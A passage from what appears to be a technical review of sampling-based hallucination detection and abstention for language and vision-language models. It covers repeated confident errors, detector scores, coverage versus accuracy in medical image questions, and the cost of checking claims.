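Busch and colleagues' results partly fit the argument. They collected three predictions per molecule and tested whether the spread of those predictions ranked errors better than the stated uncertainty did. It did in 24 of 42 comparisons on the memorised data, where recalled values tended to repeat, but in only 8 of 126 on the other data. Three predictions give a crude measure of spread, so using more might have improved the ranking.

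### When the same invention returns every time

Sampling measures how strongly a model favours a detail, whatever the reason. If a detail appears in each sample with probability $p$, it appears in all of $k$ independent samples with probability $p^k$. For ten samples, this is about 0.1% when $p = 0.5$, 35% when $p = 0.9$ and 90% when $p = 0.99$. A strong prior can therefore produce the same false detail repeatedly. GPT-4.1-mini's tendency to describe barred spirals even without an image is the kind of prior that could do this.

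*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes SelfCheckGPT as suited to detecting arbitrary inventions but not errors that a model repeats consistently. In Wienholt and colleagues' data, for example, GPT-4.1 answered questions about abnormalities consistently enough to pass the filter in 31 of 125 cases, but 28 of those 31 answers were wrong. Its accuracy on the questions that passed was 9.7%, slightly below its 12.8% accuracy on all 125.

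*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers to which models had given a probability of at least 0.95. More than 68% of one class of confident errors persisted across ten samples. A detector's score is how often it rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so 0.5 is chance. Agreement among the samples scored 0.535 for one model and 0.516 for another. Entropy, which is computed from the word probabilities, scored 0.686 and 0.732, so those probabilities contained some information that the sampled answers did not. Such high probabilities leave little room for samples to vary, which puts agreement at a disadvantage in this test, but confident errors are also the ones a reader is least likely to suspect.

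A model can also answer consistently without relying on the passages it was given. In an example from *Anchored Confabulation* (2026), a model gave the same confident answer three times because it had learned the answer in training, even though the passages were insufficient to answer the question. Such an answer may be true, but it isn't grounded in the passages.

A better test would combine repeated sampling with a change to the input, to check whether the answer depends on the image. *UniVRSE* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares a medical model's answers about the real image with its answers about a distorted copy. For a full report, the method splits the text into claims, turns each claim into a question and runs the comparison on each question. It beat its competitors on six datasets. However, another language model labelled which outputs were hallucinations, so the results depend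 partly on how accurate those labels are.

### What abstention gains and costs

Results for a system that abstains should include both its accuracy on the questions it answers and its coverage, the share of questions it answers. On the medical images, the filter raised GPT-4o's accuracy by almost 25 points but reduced its coverage to 47%. It withheld about 262 wrong answers and 110 right ones, and someone else would have to handle all 372 questions.

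Much of the gain in accuracy came from excluding difficult kinds of question. The filter kept only 11 of the 125 questions about abnormalities, so it would be of little use to a clinic that mainly wanted help with those. It also kept only 29 of 206 diagnostic cases from a second dataset. Accuracy on the easier questions, about the type of scan, the viewing plane and the organ, rose by only three to eight points.

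About 79 wrong answers would still reach a doctor, which is 11% of all the questions but 24% of the answers the doctor would receive. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* likewise points out that when a method guarantees a limit on errors as a share of all questions, that limit doesn't apply to the released answers alone.

Other attempts gained less. If Claude Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning had answered only the alerts where its self-score averaged at least 4, its accuracy would have risen from 48.9% to 53.5%, but a third of the alerts would have gone unanswered. Extended reasoning raised accuracy to 60.6% across all the alerts, and the same cut-off then added almost nothing. Chiaberge and colleagues' merger ensemble was about as accurate on the 30 galaxies with confident probabilities as on all 41. Five astronomers who reviewed 15 of Chen and colleagues' alerts had the option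 to answer "Don't Know" and used it in 8 of 75 judgements. They were right in 34% of the other 67, so they also made many errors without flagging them.

Repeated sampling also costs money. Wienholt and colleagues estimate $0.72 per question for GPT-4o, mostly for the 210 comparisons between its 15 answers. At that price, checking one claim in each of Koblischke and colleagues' galaxy captions would cost about $184,000, over a thousand times as much as the captions did. A cheaper model would reduce the cost, but each caption contains many claims, and checking more of them would raise it.

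For a caption, a system can delete uncertain claims instead of rejecting the whole text. This reduces hallucinations but causes omissions. Xiao and Wang found a sign of this trade-off in sentences describing tables. The tables supported 99% of the sentences with the lowest entropy, 79% of those in the middle and 41% of those with the highest. But sentences in the middle group were about twice as likely as those in the lowest to cover more than the reference text did (17% against 8%). A system that keeps only the claims it is most certain of may therefore retain what most descriptions already include and lose the unusual details a scientist would most want.
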